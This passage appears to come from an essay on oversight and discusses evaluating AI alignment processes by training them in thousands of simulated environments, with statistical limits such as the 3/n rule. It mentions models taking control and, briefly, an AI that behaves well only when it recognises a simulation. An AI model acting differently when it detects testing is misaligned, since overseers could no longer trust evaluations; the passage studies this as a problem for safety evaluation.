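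Amplification and debate both end with a question small enough for a person to answer. This works for the post office, where an overseer can check the version of a library, but not for deciding whether a resident suffers. Even if the debaters narrowed their disagreement to one small part of the resident's program, the overseer would still be unable to answer.

### Approving the process that makes the objects

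Overseers could also approve a method of making objects and then accept whatever it produces. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025), a talk by a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes this for AI systems. An *alignment process* is training code meant to make a model behave as people intend. Kalai suggests running the whole process in many simulated environments, each with its own artificial training data and simulated people. A short program in each environment checks whether the resulting model has failed, for example by taking control or by helping someone to cause a disaster. A simulation can also show long-term consequences that would be too dangerous to wait for in reality.

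The 3/n rule applies because the overseers draw the environments independently and at random. After 3,000 runs without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the process fails in no more than about 0.1 per cent of such environments. The same limit applies to later environments drawn in the same way.

The overseers could use this approach for the software that generates towns, treating each finished town as one trial. Like a sample of objects, these trials can only establish an upper limit on the failure rate. If that limit is one in 1,000, a million towns could still include up to 1,000 bad ones.

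The draws also have to be independent. If all 3,000 test environments come from 30 templates, and success depends only on the template, the overseers have made only 30 tests, and the process could still fail in almost 10 per cent of templates. Trying many processes also weakens the evidence. A process that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 300 tests. If developers try 100 such processes, about five will pass, and they may choose one of those.

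The greatest difficulty is that the real world may not resemble a draw from the simulated ones. Suppose reality has a feature, such as a working global internet, that appears in a share q of the test environments. If the process fails in at most a share ε of all environments, then its failure rate in environments with that feature is at most

ε/q.

If ε is 0.1 per cent, the limit on the failure rate in environments with the feature is 1 per cent when a tenth of all environments have it, and 10 per cent when a hundredth do. If fewer than one in 1,000 have it, there is no limit, and a process that always fails when the internet is present could have passed every test. An AI that behaves well only when it recognises a simulation causes the same problem.

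Kalai acknowledges that the environments must come from a range broad enough to plausibly include the real world, and argues that such a range is safer than one careful imitation of reality. If the imitation is wrong, it supports no guarantee, while a varied collection may still reveal a fault. No paper on the idea existed at the time of the talk, and Kalai described it as expensive. Each trial repeats the whole training process, so 3,000 trials would be practical only for small models, which may fail differently from large ones.

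The tests also need approval. If each of the 3,000 environments contains 1,000 simulated people, the overseers will have created three million residents before approving any. A run that detects a disaster has also simulated that disaster happening to its residents.
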